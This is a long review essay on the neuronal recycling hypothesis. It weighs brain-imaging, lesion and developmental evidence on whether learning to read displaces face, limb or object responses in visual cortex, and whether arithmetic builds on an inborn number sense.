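The confusion of b and d, which Dehaene traces to object recognition, is a different kind of evidence because the circuit's older use interferes with reading. Fernandes and Kolinsky (2015), in *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*, say that people originally see left-right mirror images as equivalent but are already sensitive to rotations in the plane of the page. If so, a child should confuse b with d, its mirror image, more readily than with q, which is b rotated 180 degrees.

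Children could learn to tell mirror images apart through schooling or just by growing older. Kolinsky and Fernandes compared three groups of adults: people who could not read, people who had learned as adults and people who had learned as children. Participants judged whether two pictures showed the same object, whichever way it faced. If vision treats mirror images alike, a mirrored pair should be as easy to judge as an identical one. Readers found it harder to ignore the reversal, even though the pictures were not letters. Felipe Pegado and colleagues had already found in another study of illiterate adults that literacy breaks mirror invariance, the tendency to treat mirror images as the same. Growing older is therefore not enough to produce the change.

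Pegado and colleagues suggest that a close link between vision and movement helps children learn the distinction. This is plausible, since the hand makes different movements to write b and d. Kimihiro Nakamura and colleagues applied magnetic pulses through the scalps of literate Japanese adults and found that the left occipitotemporal cortex plays a causal part in telling a written word from its mirror image. The changes from reading seem to be fairly narrow. A large study of children learning to read English, which Fernandes and Kolinsky also discuss, found no effect of reading on visual skills in general educational tests.

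Mirror errors are good evidence that reading takes on a limit of object recognition, as Dehaene and Cohen claimed. They are weaker evidence that the limit evolved, because a child could have learned to ignore left and right from five years of seeing objects whose identity rarely depends on the difference. The errors also do not explain the location of the word patch. Mirror invariance is useful for recognising most objects, so there is no reason to expect it only in the tissue that will later respond to words.

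### Readers who cannot see

Braille is a hard test for any explanation based on vision. Its characters are raised dots with no strokes or junctions, and blind readers can't place them at the centre of their gaze. Yet Ghuman and colleagues describe a study in which eight blind people read real and nonsense Braille, and the difference in activity between the two peaked in almost the same place as sighted readers' response to print. Deaf people also activate this area when they read sign language or fingerspelling.

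Touch could activate this part of the brain in at least two ways. Signals could come back from the language areas or, in people who went blind later in life, from visual memories of letters. In people blind from birth, early visual cortex may instead keep connections from the other senses that vision would normally eliminate. Signals from the fingers could then follow the same route forward as signals from the eyes in sighted people. Few studies have compared people born blind with people who lost their sight later, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

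Comparing real Braille words with nonsense Braille controls for touch but not for language. Real words have meanings and familiar pronunciations, and activity in the word patch could reflect either. The result supports Hannagan and colleagues' argument that visual constraints cannot explain the patch's location, but it is weaker evidence that the patch has the same function in blind and sighted readers.

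### An area for reading, or for naming things?

The neuroscientists Cathy Price and Joseph Devlin deny that the area is specialised for written words. In their interactive account, it contains "general purpose analyzers of visual forms", which people use for objects as well as words, and its apparent preference for words comes from the signals it exchanges with regions that handle sound and meaning. Price's review of two decades of brain imaging, *A review and synthesis of the first 20 years of PET*, reports that the responses to letters, words and objects are remarkably similar. It criticises the studies that found more activity for words than for pictures for not controlling for differences in sound and meaning, and for using simple tasks such as spotting a repeated image.

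Mitchell and colleagues found a strong response to text even when people ignored the images, which answers part of this criticism. But skilled readers can hardly help reading a word in plain view, so their language areas might still send signals back while they watch a coloured dot.

Electrical stimulation is a better test, because Price and Devlin's account implies that disturbing the area should affect objects as well as words. Ghuman and colleagues combine evidence from several groups of patients, including a map of stimulation effects in 49 people. Current in the VWFA disrupted reading but not object naming, while current further forward and nearer the midline disrupted both. One patient whose VWFA was surgically removed had lasting trouble reading, especially longer words, but showed no such trouble in responding to faces and pictures of objects. Price and Devlin could reply that objects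 are easier than words to recognise from partial information, so a mild disturbance might affect only reading. That would explain some of the results, but it less naturally explains why stimulating nearby sites affects both and stimulating other sites affects only naming.

### Lips, gestures and names

Ghuman and colleagues accept that the area becomes specialised for words, but they emphasise its connections more than its local computations. They think reading uses two older pathways that already link what we see to language. One links the movements of a speaker's lips, and perhaps some gestures, to the sounds of speech. These links are fairly systematic, like those between letters and sounds that let a reader pronounce an invented word such as "lerm". The other pathway links objects, people and places to their names. These links are arbitrary, so the pathway would suit a word like "yacht",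 whose spelling is a poor guide to its sound. The word patch forms where visual information can enter both pathways.

The evidence for the naming pathway is reasonably good. Damage towards the front of the temporal lobe often impairs both naming things and reading irregular words, and stimulating the same general area can disrupt both. The pathway also fits what Li and colleagues found in newborns, whose connections to the language network as a whole did not clearly distinguish the future word site from object regions.

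The evidence on lip-reading is more limited. In one study of two stroke patients, the one with damage on the left could recognise faces but could no longer read or lip-read, while the one with damage on the right could lip-read but not recognise faces. Losing both reading and lip-reading doesn't prove that they share a circuit, because a stroke can damage neighbouring circuits together. People with phonological dyslexia, who have particular difficulty sounding out unfamiliar words, also tend to be poor lip-readers. But they may have trouble with speech sounds generally, which would affect both skills even if they used separate pathways. Ghuman and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone has tested whether the VWFA itself helps to distinguish mouth shapes.

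The Massachusetts study does not provide such a test, because the faces it showed the children were still photographs with neutral expressions, which cannot be lip-read. The lack of a preference for those faces in the children's future word patches at age five therefore leaves the question open. A better experiment would show moving lips to children who cannot yet read, then check whether the tissue that responded goes on to respond to words. If it does, the recycling hypothesis and Ghuman and colleagues' model would both have a specific older function for the patch. The next step would be to find out whether that function survives, because their model, unlike the version of recycling they criticise, does not require reading to displace it.

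Ghuman and colleagues also propose a test for adults, based on the McGurk effect, in which a person who hears "ba" while watching lips say "ga" often perceives "da". If reading and lip-reading share a pathway, stimulating some parts of it should both interrupt reading and make the person hear the plain "ba".

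## Whether reading displaces the recognition of faces and objects

Before a child can read, the cortex that will become the word patch already responds to some kinds of pictures. Researchers disagree about what happens to those responses when the child learns letters, and have proposed four main accounts.

Displacement means that reading weakens a response the patch already had, much as an artificial network can lose the ability to do an old task when it learns a new one. Blocking means that reading prevents a response from developing, so a patch that would have come to respond to faces, say, responds to words instead. Overlay means that the patch gains a response to words and keeps its old response at full strength. On the uncommitted cortex account, the patch had no strong preference and was not about to acquire one, so its new response to words doesn't displace or block another.

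The table gives invented values for the response of a single patch, on an arbitrary scale, with faces as the older category. The last column shows the same patch at the same later age in someone who never learned to read.

| Account | Words, before | Words, after | Faces, before | Faces, after | Faces, later, without reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Blocking | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
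| Overlay | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Uncommitted cortex | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The response to words is the same in every row, so measuring it can't distinguish the accounts. A study that follows children as they learn to read can detect displacement, because the face response falls from 5 to 2, but it can't tell blocking from uncommitted cortex, because the face response is 1 throughout in both. A study that compares adult readers with adults who can't read can't tell displacement from blocking, because readers respond less to faces under both (2 against 5 under displacement, 1 against 4 under blocking). Several of the results below look contradictory only because the researchers made different comparisons. Different accounts can also be true of different categories in the same patch, which might lose one response, keep another and never develop a third.

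### Adults who never learned to read

The idea that reading takes over cortex used for recognizing faces comes largely from a 2010 study in which Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. *The emergence of the visual word form* (Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene, 2018) reports that the response to words at the usual site of the word area rose with reading speed. In better readers, the response to faces was slightly lower on the left side of the brain and much higher on the right. People who had learned to read as adults had a word area, but it responded only moderately, and words also activated a wider stretch of visual cortex on both sides.

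The loss on the left was small. Readers and non-readers had similar responses at the point that responded most to faces, and differed only 8 or 12 millimetres away, towards the edge of the face area. The study also had only ten non-readers, and people who never went to school differ from people who did in many ways besides reading. Most importantly, nobody had scanned these adults as children, so readers may once have had the larger face response seen in non-readers and lost it, or they may never have developed it.

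A study in India did not find this loss. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, scanned more than 90 adults, ranging from completely illiterate to highly literate. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' press release, *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, reports that the areas for faces, houses and tools were in the same places in readers as in non-readers, and were no smaller. Falk Huettig, one of the researchers, describes the word area as "overlaid upon these, remaining responsive to other visual categories". Activity for letters and for faces was more alike in readers than in non-readers, especially on the left.

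This is the best evidence for overlay in adults, and the larger sample makes it hard to dismiss. It doesn't quite refute the 2010 result, because a small difference around the edge of the face area could easily disappear in a different group of people. The similarity between responses to letters and faces is also ambiguous, since a voxel cannot show whether the same neurons respond to both.

### Ten children, before and after starting school

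Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by following individual children. They scanned ten French six-year-olds six times, about every two months, from the summer before school to the end of the first year. Eight of them returned for a seventh scan a year later. At the start, none could read more than seven words a minute, and by the end of the second year they averaged about 59. During the scans, the children saw words, numbers, tools such as scissors and spoons, houses, faces and headless bodies. They pressed a button whenever the cartoon character Waldo appeared, which kept them attentive without requiring them to read.

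The word response appeared two to four months after school began, in its adult position. The researchers identified each child's word-selective voxels in the last two scans and checked how the same voxels had responded earlier. Averaged over the first five scans, their response relative to rest was 0.51 for tools, 0.32 for bodies, 0.11 for houses and 0.09 for faces. These preferences did not change detectably as the children learned to read. The pattern of activity that tools produced in these voxels was reliable before school and remained stable afterwards. Elsewhere on the underside of the brain, the areas for faces, bodies, houses and tools did not shrink or move.

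These results are strong evidence against the idea that reading takes over the face area. The future word patch hardly responded to faces to begin with, and its weak response to tools survived, which looks like overlay. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues also describe the site as relatively uncommitted, but their evidence for this is weaker. They measured commitment directly by calculating how much each voxel's response differed between tools, houses, faces and bodies, and the future word voxels were no less committed than the voxels around them. It is therefore safer to describe the site as "weakly tuned to tools" than as "uncommitted".

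As the children got older, voxels in the surrounding cortex became more selective among the picture categories, while the word voxels did not. This would be expected if words had blocked that development. But all ten children learned to read, so we can't know how the word voxels would have developed otherwise. The researchers had also chosen children who could lie still and knew few letters, and with only ten of them, a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

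### Hands, faces and words in older children

*The emergence of the visual word form* did not treat hands, arms and legs as a separate category from bodies. That may matter a good deal, because a study that did so found changes in the regions selective for limbs. *Cortical recycling in high-level visual cortex during childhood development* (Nordt, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) followed 29 children, aged 5 to 12 at the first scan, for one to five years. The regions selective for words and faces grew, while those selective for limbs shrank and became less selective. The more a child's limb selectivity fell, the more selectivity for words and faces rose in the same tissue. Nordt and colleagues concluded that this cortex had switched from processing limbs to processing words and faces.

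This is the best evidence that displacement happens during the school years. It also fits poorly with the older account that words displace faces, because the cortex responding to faces expanded in the same years as the cortex responding to words. If the two competed for a fixed amount of cortex, we would expect the share responding to faces to shrink.

The study cannot establish that reading caused the response to limbs to decline, because children's viewing habits also change. Studies of eye movements show that children look more at hands in a photograph, while adults look more at text. *Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood* reports a similar decline on the side of the brain, away from the word patch, and suggests that these habits may explain part of it. If people look at hands less as they grow up, the response to hands could fade even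 in someone who never went to school. However, the decline was greater on the left. A change in where people look doesn't readily explain that, but reading does, at least on the underside of the brain, because the word patch is on the left.

No one knows whether the loss matters to the child. The National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study shows children recycle brain regions when acquiring new skills* leaves any effects on behaviour to future research. A smaller hand area may work less well, or the remaining tissue may do the job just as well.

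### A randomised trial with five-year-olds

In all of these studies, people learned to read as they got older or went to school. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* separated learning to read from age and schooling by randomly assigning 48 children aged about five to one of two summer camps. At one camp, children learned letters, their sounds and how to blend those sounds into short words. At the other, they worked on vocabulary, grammar and understanding stories, and saw no text. Both camps had experienced teachers, groups of six, the same daily schedule and 30 hours of teaching over two weeks.

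Before and after, MEG recorded the children's brain activity while they looked at cars, children's faces, and invented words in distorted lettering. The main analysis averaged the signal from the usual site of the word area between 135 and 235 milliseconds after each image appeared.

Children in the letter camp learned more letters and could sound out more invented words than the other children. In the visual cortex, the response to words relative to cars rose in the letter group compared with the language group (p = 0.002). For words relative to faces, the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.41).

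The result for cars is consistent with competition between words and objects, but it is hard to interpret. Much of the difference came from a fall in the language group's response to words, which no theory had predicted. The response to words barely rose in the letter group, and the response to cars did not change significantly in either group. After two weeks, the letter group still had no significant preference for words over the other images.

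If words take resources from faces, the children whose response to words rises most should show the largest fall for faces, but in the letter group the two changes were positively correlated (+0.48). The correlation between changes for words and cars was +0.40, which just missed significance. This does not show that learning letters improves the response to faces, since a child who was more alert at the second recording, or whose signal was cleaner, would show a rise for everything. Across both groups, the correlation between words and faces was only 0.10. The researchers also tested 16 more children who attended the letter camp without random assignment. When they pooled these children with the original letter group, the response to words clearly rose while the responses to faces and cars stayed stable.

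The trial is therefore good evidence against rapid displacement. It is weaker evidence about the exact tissue involved, because MEG cannot separate the left word area from the face patches next to it, so a small gain in one could mask a small loss in the other. Two weeks is also far too short to reveal blocking, which is a failure to develop over years.

### Why faces are stronger on the right

Learning to read may explain why most people respond more strongly to faces in the right hemisphere. If the response to words develops on the left and stops the face area there from expanding, the response to faces will develop more on the right. Several results fit this explanation. In the ten French children, the response to faces in the right fusiform gyrus rose with reading speed, even after the researchers adjusted for age. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that nine-year-olds who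 read normally had a more right-sided response to faces than children with dyslexia.

The parts of the visual field that these regions cover also change. *Development differentially sculpts receptive fields across early and high-level human visual cortex* reports that, between childhood and adulthood, word regions on the left and face regions on the right come to favour the centre of gaze more strongly, while word regions on the right and face regions on the left shift away from it. This looks like a division of labour between the hemispheres, since reading and face recognition both rely most on central vision. However, these changes occur with age, and reading may not cause them.

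If words push faces to the right, then adults whose word response is especially left-sided should have an especially right-sided response to faces. Blauch, Plaut and colleagues (2025), in *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex*, tested this in 55 right-handed young adults. For each category they added up the selective response S in each hemisphere and calculated a laterality index:

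LI = (S_left − S_right) / (S_left + S_right)

The index is +1 if all of the response is on the left and −1 if all of it is on the right. A trade-off would appear as a negative correlation between the index for text and the index for faces, but none of the three correlations was negative. With the standard measure of selectivity, the correlation was 0.08, effectively zero. When the researchers measured each response against a blank screen, it was strongly positive, at 0.71, and it fell to 0.32 once they allowed for the laterality of the response to objects.

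The correlation between word and face areas depends heavily on what each measure subtracts. Suppose a study measures the word area as words minus faces, W − F, and the face area as faces minus words, F − W. Each is the other with its sign reversed, so anything that raises one lowers the other, whether or not the brain regions compete. Blauch and colleagues suspect that this explains an earlier finding that children with a larger left word area had a smaller left face area. Subtracting the response to objects from both measures pushes the correlation upwards instead, because a person with an unusual response to objects will have unusual values for both. Blauch and colleagues took the two measurements in separate scanner runs, which removes shared noise but not this bias, and they admit that none of the available baselines is ideal.

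They also looked for trade-offs in the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. Faces did trade off with tools, in that people with a more left-sided response to tools tended to have a more right-sided response to faces. But the correlation in the main face region had a magnitude of only about 0.17, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation between people. Responses to faces and bodies tended to favor the same side.

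Face recognition may also favor the right hemisphere for a reason outside the visual cortex. Language on the left might compete with social understanding in the temporal lobe and push it to the right, and face recognition might develop near the social areas it serves. Blauch and colleagues found some support for this, but the correlations were weak, and the link with social processing appeared only for emotional faces and only when they relaxed their criterion for right-handedness.

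Their main result counts against the claim that reading explains the lateralisation of face processing, but it doesn't rule the claim out, because everyone in the study could read well. Learning to read might shift face processing to the right hemisphere by a similar amount in nearly everyone, and comparing readers who differ only slightly would not detect that shift. A study would have to include people who never learned to read, as the 2010 study did.

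### Why the results differ

The different baselines also help to explain the disagreement over displacement. Selectivity is a difference between responses, so it can fall even when the response to the preferred category stays the same. In the table's overlay row, the patch's response to faces stays at 5 while its response to words rises from 1 to 6, so its preference for faces over words falls from 4 to −1. Counting face-selective voxels would show that the patch had stopped being selective for faces, while measuring its response to faces would show no change. So a fall in limb selectivity doesn't by itself show that the response to limbs became weaker.

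The choice of pictures is another reason. The French children's future word patch preferred tools, and the American children's was weakly selective for limbs. Blauch and colleagues note that responses to tools and hands overlap on the underside of the brain, probably because people often see the two together, so both studies may be describing the same tissue. If the French children had seen pictures of hands, the study might have found a stronger earlier preference. It might also have found a loss, because the response to hands can fade even if the response to tools remains.

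The studies also cover different lengths of time. The trial lasted two weeks, the French study at most two years and the American one up to five, while the adults had been reading, or not reading, for decades. The face area keeps growing until late adolescence, and *Cross-sectional and longitudinal changes in category-selectivity in visual cortex* notes that regions for objects and scenes appear to mature earlier than those for faces and words. A seven-year-old who has been reading for a year has therefore had little time to fall behind, since other children are still gaining face territory at twelve. The blocking account predicts no loss in the French children and a difference in adults, which is what the researchers found.

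Age also affects how the brain learns to read. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues mention an illiterate adult they scanned repeatedly during two years of learning to read. The brain's response to written words grew slowly and steadily over months, without the sudden rise seen in the six-year-olds. People who learn to read as adults may have to fit words into cortex that already responds to other categories, so their results are a poor guide to what a child loses by learning to read.

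Averaging across people explains some of the remaining disagreement between the studies, because it blurs the borders between neighbouring patches. The 2010 study compared groups, so it was open to this error. The French study compared each child with himself or herself, so its finding that the patches are separate deserves more weight.

### Losing faces without losing words

Brain scans can show that a response changed, but not whether anyone recognises faces less well as a result. People with brain damage provide indirect evidence. Someone with prosopagnosia has great difficulty recognising faces, often including those of family members. If words and faces depended on the same neurons, people with prosopagnosia should also have trouble reading, and people with pure alexia should also have trouble recognising faces.

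*Face and Word Recognition Can Be Selectively Affected by Brain Injury* (Robotham and Starrfelt, 2017) reviews 15 studies that tested whether face or word recognition can be impaired without the other. Reading is often intact in people with prosopagnosia, an impairment in recognizing faces. In one study, four of five patients with prosopagnosia after brain damage performed normally on all seven reading tests. In another, ten people with lifelong prosopagnosia read normally on four sensitive tests. One person with face-recognition problems after a head injury read 364 words a minute. Some patients had a subtler problem with text. They could sort words by identity but had difficulty sorting them by handwriting or font, which is perhaps closer to telling faces apart.

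The evidence for the reverse case, lost reading with intact face recognition, is weaker. One patient could no longer read normally after epilepsy surgery but did well on a crude 25-item face test. Other studies found mild problems with faces in people with pure alexia. Among 19 patients with left-sided brain damage or signs of letter-by-letter reading, half were individually impaired at naming or matching faces, and those who were slower to tell faces apart also tended to read worse. This could mean that words and faces share tissue in the left hemisphere, or that a stroke there usually damages two separate but neighbouring regions.

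These cases count against a strong form of overlay in which words and faces use all the same neurons, but not against displacement or blocking. If reading had completely displaced face recognition from a patch, an adult who lost that patch would lose only reading, so complete displacement would produce separate deficits. Robotham and Starrfelt suggest that competition during development might explain why the evidence is lopsided.

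Another approach is to make healthy people process a face and a word at once. People see a face as a whole, so they find it hard to judge the left half while ignoring the right. The right half interferes less if the experimenter slides it down out of line. The size of this difference measures holistic processing, the tendency to take in the whole even when told to attend to a part. Skilled readers show a similar effect with words. Paulo Ventura and colleagues laid words over faces and found that an intact word reduced the holistic processing of a face, and an intact face reduced the holistic processing of a word.

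Ventura, Pereira and Liu (2026), in *Category specificity in holistic processing*, repeated the experiment with bodies to test whether any two complex images would interfere in this way. In one version, 34 people judged the left halves of bodies with faces laid over them, and in the other, 39 people did the same with words. The researchers found no reliable interference and concluded that the conflict between words and faces does not extend to bodies.

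The control is weak, though. In the version with faces, the bodies did not produce the normal holistic effect, so there was little for a face to disrupt. In the version with words, the effect on accuracy was the reverse of the normal one, with the right half interfering more when it was out of line. There was also a hint that words made a difference (p = 0.025), but it did not survive correction for multiple comparisons. The earlier result still suggests that words and faces share some limited resource in skilled readers. But the interference was over a quarter of a second, and it doesn't establish that learning to read made anyone worse at recognizing faces.

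More direct evidence counts against displacement. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* cites work linking literacy with better recognition of faces and objects, and finds no behavioural study in which literacy harmed any other part of visual perception. The change in how readers see mirror images is a partial exception. The ten French children's memory for faces also improved over two years. Time at school predicted this improvement better than age did, but reading speed did not improve the prediction.

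### The revised hypothesis

Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues revised the recycling hypothesis to fit their results. In their new version, the underside of a six-year-old's brain contains small columns of cortex that already respond to faces, houses or tools, mixed with others that are still labile, meaning they could take on various jobs. Learning to read recruits labile columns in the place best suited to words and leaves the established ones alone. If a child does not learn to read, responses to tools and faces gradually spread into the labile columns there from neighbouring cortex.

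The revised hypothesis combines three of the four accounts, at different scales, and drops displacement. An individual column is uncommitted before it responds to words. A voxel that contains both tool columns and word columns will look like overlay in a scanner. Over the following years, the word columns block the spread of responses to faces.

The researchers also allow that one population of neurons might handle both tools and words. Suppose that x lists the activity of every neuron in the patch, and that another brain area detects tools from a weighted sum, t·x. After someone learns to read, each word adds a pattern of activity, a·w. The tool signal becomes t·(x + a·w) = t·x + a(t·w), which is unchanged if t·w = 0. With enough neurons, many patterns meet this condition, so a patch can take on a new category without disturbing the old one. The French study's voxels were 3 millimetres on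 each side, but scans with voxels smaller than a millimetre might show whether the tool and word responses come from separate columns.

This version of the hypothesis predicts that reading will reduce the territory that faces would otherwise have gained in the left hemisphere. This is a loss only compared with what would have happened if the person had never learned to read, and the right hemisphere may make up for it. The hypothesis does not predict that a reader will recognise fewer people. It mostly drops the original expectation that some existing ability would suffer, and a finding of no loss in six-year-olds now counts as support.

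This makes the hypothesis more accurate but harder to test, because researchers would need to follow children who do and do not learn to read, in otherwise similar circumstances, into their teens. If the left face area grew equally in both groups, the blocking hypothesis would be wrong. Researchers can rarely make this comparison, since keeping children from learning to read would be unethical. In some places, however, children still miss school for other reasons, and studying those with late or interrupted schooling would provide part of the contrast.

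Competition between two cultural skills is easier to study, since nobody has to go without schooling. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues cite professional musicians who started reading music at three or four. Printed music activates a large area of their visual cortex, and their word area is in a slightly different place from other people's. Two skills that children learn in the same years may well compete for cortex that can still change easily, even if neither takes any from face recognition.

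The limb results are harder to reconcile with the revised hypothesis. If words take over columns that responded to hands, then reading does displace established responses, at least for one category. Defenders could reply that the limb response was weak to begin with, or that it faded because older children look at hands less, and that words merely moved into the space. Scans of children who read very little but are otherwise developing normally would help to decide, because if that reply is right, their limb areas should shrink as much as those of children who read.

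## Arithmetic and the sense of quantity

The older function behind arithmetic is easier to identify than the one behind reading. Researchers still disagree about what the future word patch does before a child learns to read. Dehaene proposes that arithmetic builds on the number sense, the ability to judge approximate quantity without counting, which researchers can observe in babies and animals. Showing that people still use this ability when they do sums is harder.

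### How the number sense works

Someone who glances at two bowls, one with 8 cherries and one with 16, can tell which has more. *The Sense of Number in Fish* gives the rule behind such judgements, Weber's law. The smallest change a person or animal can notice (ΔN) is a constant fraction (k) of the starting amount (N), so ΔN/N = k. Difficulty therefore depends on the ratio between two quantities, not their difference. Telling 8 from 16 is as easy as telling 16 from 32, because both ratios are 2. Telling 8 from 12 is harder, and telling 16 from 20 is harder still, although both pairs differ by four.

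A common model treats each estimate of n items as a random draw from a bell curve centred on n, with a standard deviation of w·n. The chance of correctly picking the larger of two groups is then

P = Φ(|n₁ − n₂| / (w√(n₁² + n₂²)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling both numbers changes nothing, because the factor of two cancels out. If w is 0.25, the model gives 96% for 8 against 16 and for 16 against 32, but 87% for 8 against 12 and only 51% for 87 against 88, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

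The law doesn't cover very small groups. People recognise one to about four items quickly and almost without error, an ability psychologists call subitizing. In *Distinct neuronal representation of small and large numbers*, Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2023) recorded single neurons in patients judging numbers and found that the coding changed at around four. This suggests that people use separate mechanisms for small and large groups.

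### Babies, animals and number neurons

Núñez (2017), in *Is There Really an Evolved Capacity for Number?*, reviews the evidence for an inborn sense of quantity, then disputes what it means. Babies three or four days old can tell two items from three. At six months they can tell 8 items from 16, but not from 12. Dolphins, horses, black bears, dogs, salamanders and several kinds of fish can choose the larger of two groups.

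Some of the more spectacular animal results call for caution. *The Social Relevance of Numbers* cites the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was watching its questioner for unintended cues about when to stop tapping. Modern experiments guard against this, but many depend on long training. In one task that Núñez cites, monkeys could tell apart groups whose sizes were in a 3:4 ratio with 75% accuracy after more than four months and 20,000 trials.

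Animals' behavior without such training is better evidence. *Universal and uniquely human factors in spontaneous number perception* describes tests in which participants could base a choice on number or on other quantities. Several primate species, and people of different ages and cultures, tended to use number. The tendency was stronger in American children and Tsimane' adults with more education, so culture seems to strengthen even this ability.

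Neurons that respond to number may be the basis of the sense of quantity. In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007) found monkey neurons whose activity rose or fell steadily as the number of dots increased from 2 to 32. The effect appeared within a tenth of a second and did not depend on the size, density or colour of the dots. Other monkey neurons are tuned to a particular number, firing most for that number and less for numbers further from it.

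Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018), in *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, found neurons in people that were tuned to particular numbers. Nine patients with electrodes in their brains added and subtracted numbers from 1 to 5, shown as dots or digits. Of the 585 neurons recorded, 16% responded to the number of dots, however the dots were laid out. A neuron that fired most for three dots fired less for two or four and less again for one or five. This overlap could explain why people confuse nearby quantities. Five, the largest number in the experiment, was the number that most often drew the strongest response. Some of these neurons may therefore just fire more when there are more dots, rather than being tuned to five.

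The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, rather than in the parietal areas that matter most to the recycling hypothesis. *Intracranial recordings show evidence of numerosity tuning in human parietal cortex* helps fill this gap by reporting parietal sites that were tuned to one and to seven dots and did not respond to pictures of faces, letters or houses.

A lifetime of looking at groups of things might produce neurons tuned to number, so finding them in an adult doesn't prove that natural selection favoured a sense of number. Some artificial networks develop similar units just by learning from pictures. The newborns are better evidence because they have had only days to learn.

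### Dots and digits in the intraparietal sulcus

Under the recycling hypothesis, children learn digits by repurposing the brain circuit that already handles quantity. According to the overview of Dehaene's chapter on education, parts of the parietal lobe detect quantity automatically in infants and other primates, and damage there causes acalculia, the loss of the ability to calculate.

The main evidence that digits use this circuit is a distance effect in the intraparietal sulcus, where activity distinguishes numbers better when they are further apart. Núñez notes that researchers have found this effect for both dots and digits. It also appears in people's behaviour. Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer reported in 1967 that people take longer to pick the larger of two digits when the digits are close, as with 8 and 9, than when they are far apart, as with 2 and 9. Someone who just looked up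 the order of the digits would have no reason to be slower with 8 and 9.

Like the confusion between b and d, this may be a limit of the older ability that survives in the new skill. But it could also come from learned associations, even if digits had no connection with the number sense. A child hears 9 described as "big" and 2 as "small" far more often than the reverse, while 8 and 9 are both usually "big", which could make 8 and 9 slower to compare.

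Shared activity in the intraparietal sulcus is also weak evidence by itself, because the region has many uses. *On the functional independence of numerical acuity and visual working memory* describes how its activity rises with the number of objects a person holds in mind, then levels off when memory is full. *Anticipation of difficult tasks* cites a study in which the region became active when people merely expected to compare numbers. Tasks with dots and tasks with digits might both activate it because they require attention and memory.

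Magnetic stimulation is a more direct test. *The brain lateralization and development of math functions* reports that stimulation studies have shown a role for both parietal lobes in processing quantity, although the results don't always match those from fMRI. Together with acalculia, this is good evidence that parietal cortex is necessary for normal arithmetic, but it doesn't show that arithmetic uses the same neurons as the number sense.

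### Adding by looking right

Knops, Thirion and colleagues (2009), in *Recruitment of an area involved in eye movements during mental arithmetic*, looked for reuse of a different parietal circuit. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns, to tell from brain activity whether a person was looking left or right. Without further training, the classifier could also separate addition from subtraction using activity recorded during arithmetic, whether the problems used digits or dots. According to *The Developmental Trajectory of the Operational Momentum Effect*, the classifier treated approximate additions as movements to the right, and the shared activity was in the posterior superior parietal lobule, near the top of the brain.

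A pattern learned from one task predicted something about the other, which is more informative than finding that the two tasks activate overlapping areas on a brain scan. Knops and colleagues suggest that mental arithmetic takes over circuits for spatial position. A person adding 8 to 15 might shift attention to the right along an imaginary number line.

More mundane explanations are possible. *Impaired Arithmetic Fact Retrieval in an Adult with Developmental Dyscalculia* warns that the activity its own scans showed in this region during subtraction might come from actual eye movements. The same could be true of Knops and colleagues' result if people's eyes drifted to the right as they added. *Spatial biases during mental arithmetic* reports that people associate the plus sign with the right and the minus sign with the left, so the sign alone might produce a spatial pattern.

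*Spatial grounding of symbolic arithmetic* shifted people's gaze up or down while they solved two-digit problems, to test whether the link affects calculation. The shifts influenced their answers but not how many they got right, and calculating also moved their gaze in a direction that matched the operation. These results suggest that the link is real but modest.

The number line may be partly cultural. Núñez, Cooperrider and Wassmann (2012), in *Number Concepts without Number Lines*, asked Yupno adults in Papua New Guinea to place numbers along a line. Those who had never been to school used only the two ends, although they had exact concepts of number. If schooling teaches people to spread numbers evenly along a line, the number line would be a good example of recycling, since a cultural invention would have given an eye-movement circuit a new use. But the circuit's older function would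 then be spatial attention, with little role for the number sense.

### A patch for digits

People have to recognise written digits before they can calculate with them. In 2013, Jennifer Shum and colleagues reported that they had used electrodes on the brain to locate a patch in the inferior temporal gyrus that responds selectively to numerals. *Anticipation of difficult tasks* notes that later recordings confirmed a preference for numerals over similar shapes.

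Brain scans have been less consistent. *Investigating the visual number form area* (Merkley, Conrad and colleagues, 2019) describes a search that instead found a response to digits in the left angular gyrus. This may be partly because the number form area lies close to the ear canal, where air distorts the scanner's signal.

A separate patch for digits is hard to explain by their appearance, because digits are made of the same kinds of strokes as letters, and 5 looks more like S than like 4. Hannagan and colleagues' explanation, based on the area's connections, fits better. *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development* (Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene, 2018) cites a test by Sami Abboud and colleagues in people blind from birth, who used a device that turns images into sound. The area responded more when people treated I, V and X as Roman numerals than when they treated them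 as letters.

These results support the claim that the brain comes to process cultural symbols in predictable regions. They offer less support for the claim that digits inherit anything from the number sense, because a person can recognise a 7 without knowing how many seven is.

### What mathematicians use

*Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2016) examines whether the older circuit also contributes to mathematics that has little to do with counting. The researchers scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 non-mathematicians of equal academic standing. Participants heard statements from algebra, analysis, geometry and topology, mixed with statements about history and nature, such as the claim that ancient Greeks enslaved citizens who could not pay their debts. They had four seconds to judge each statement true, false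 or meaningless.

In the mathematicians, all four fields activated the intraparietal sulcus, the inferior temporal cortex and parts of the frontal lobes on both sides. The classic language areas showed little activation. Difficulty doesn't explain the difference, because the mathematicians scored about the same on both kinds of statement (63% and 65% correct), and easy mathematics still activated these areas more than hard general knowledge did. The same areas also respond to numbers and formulas in non-mathematicians.

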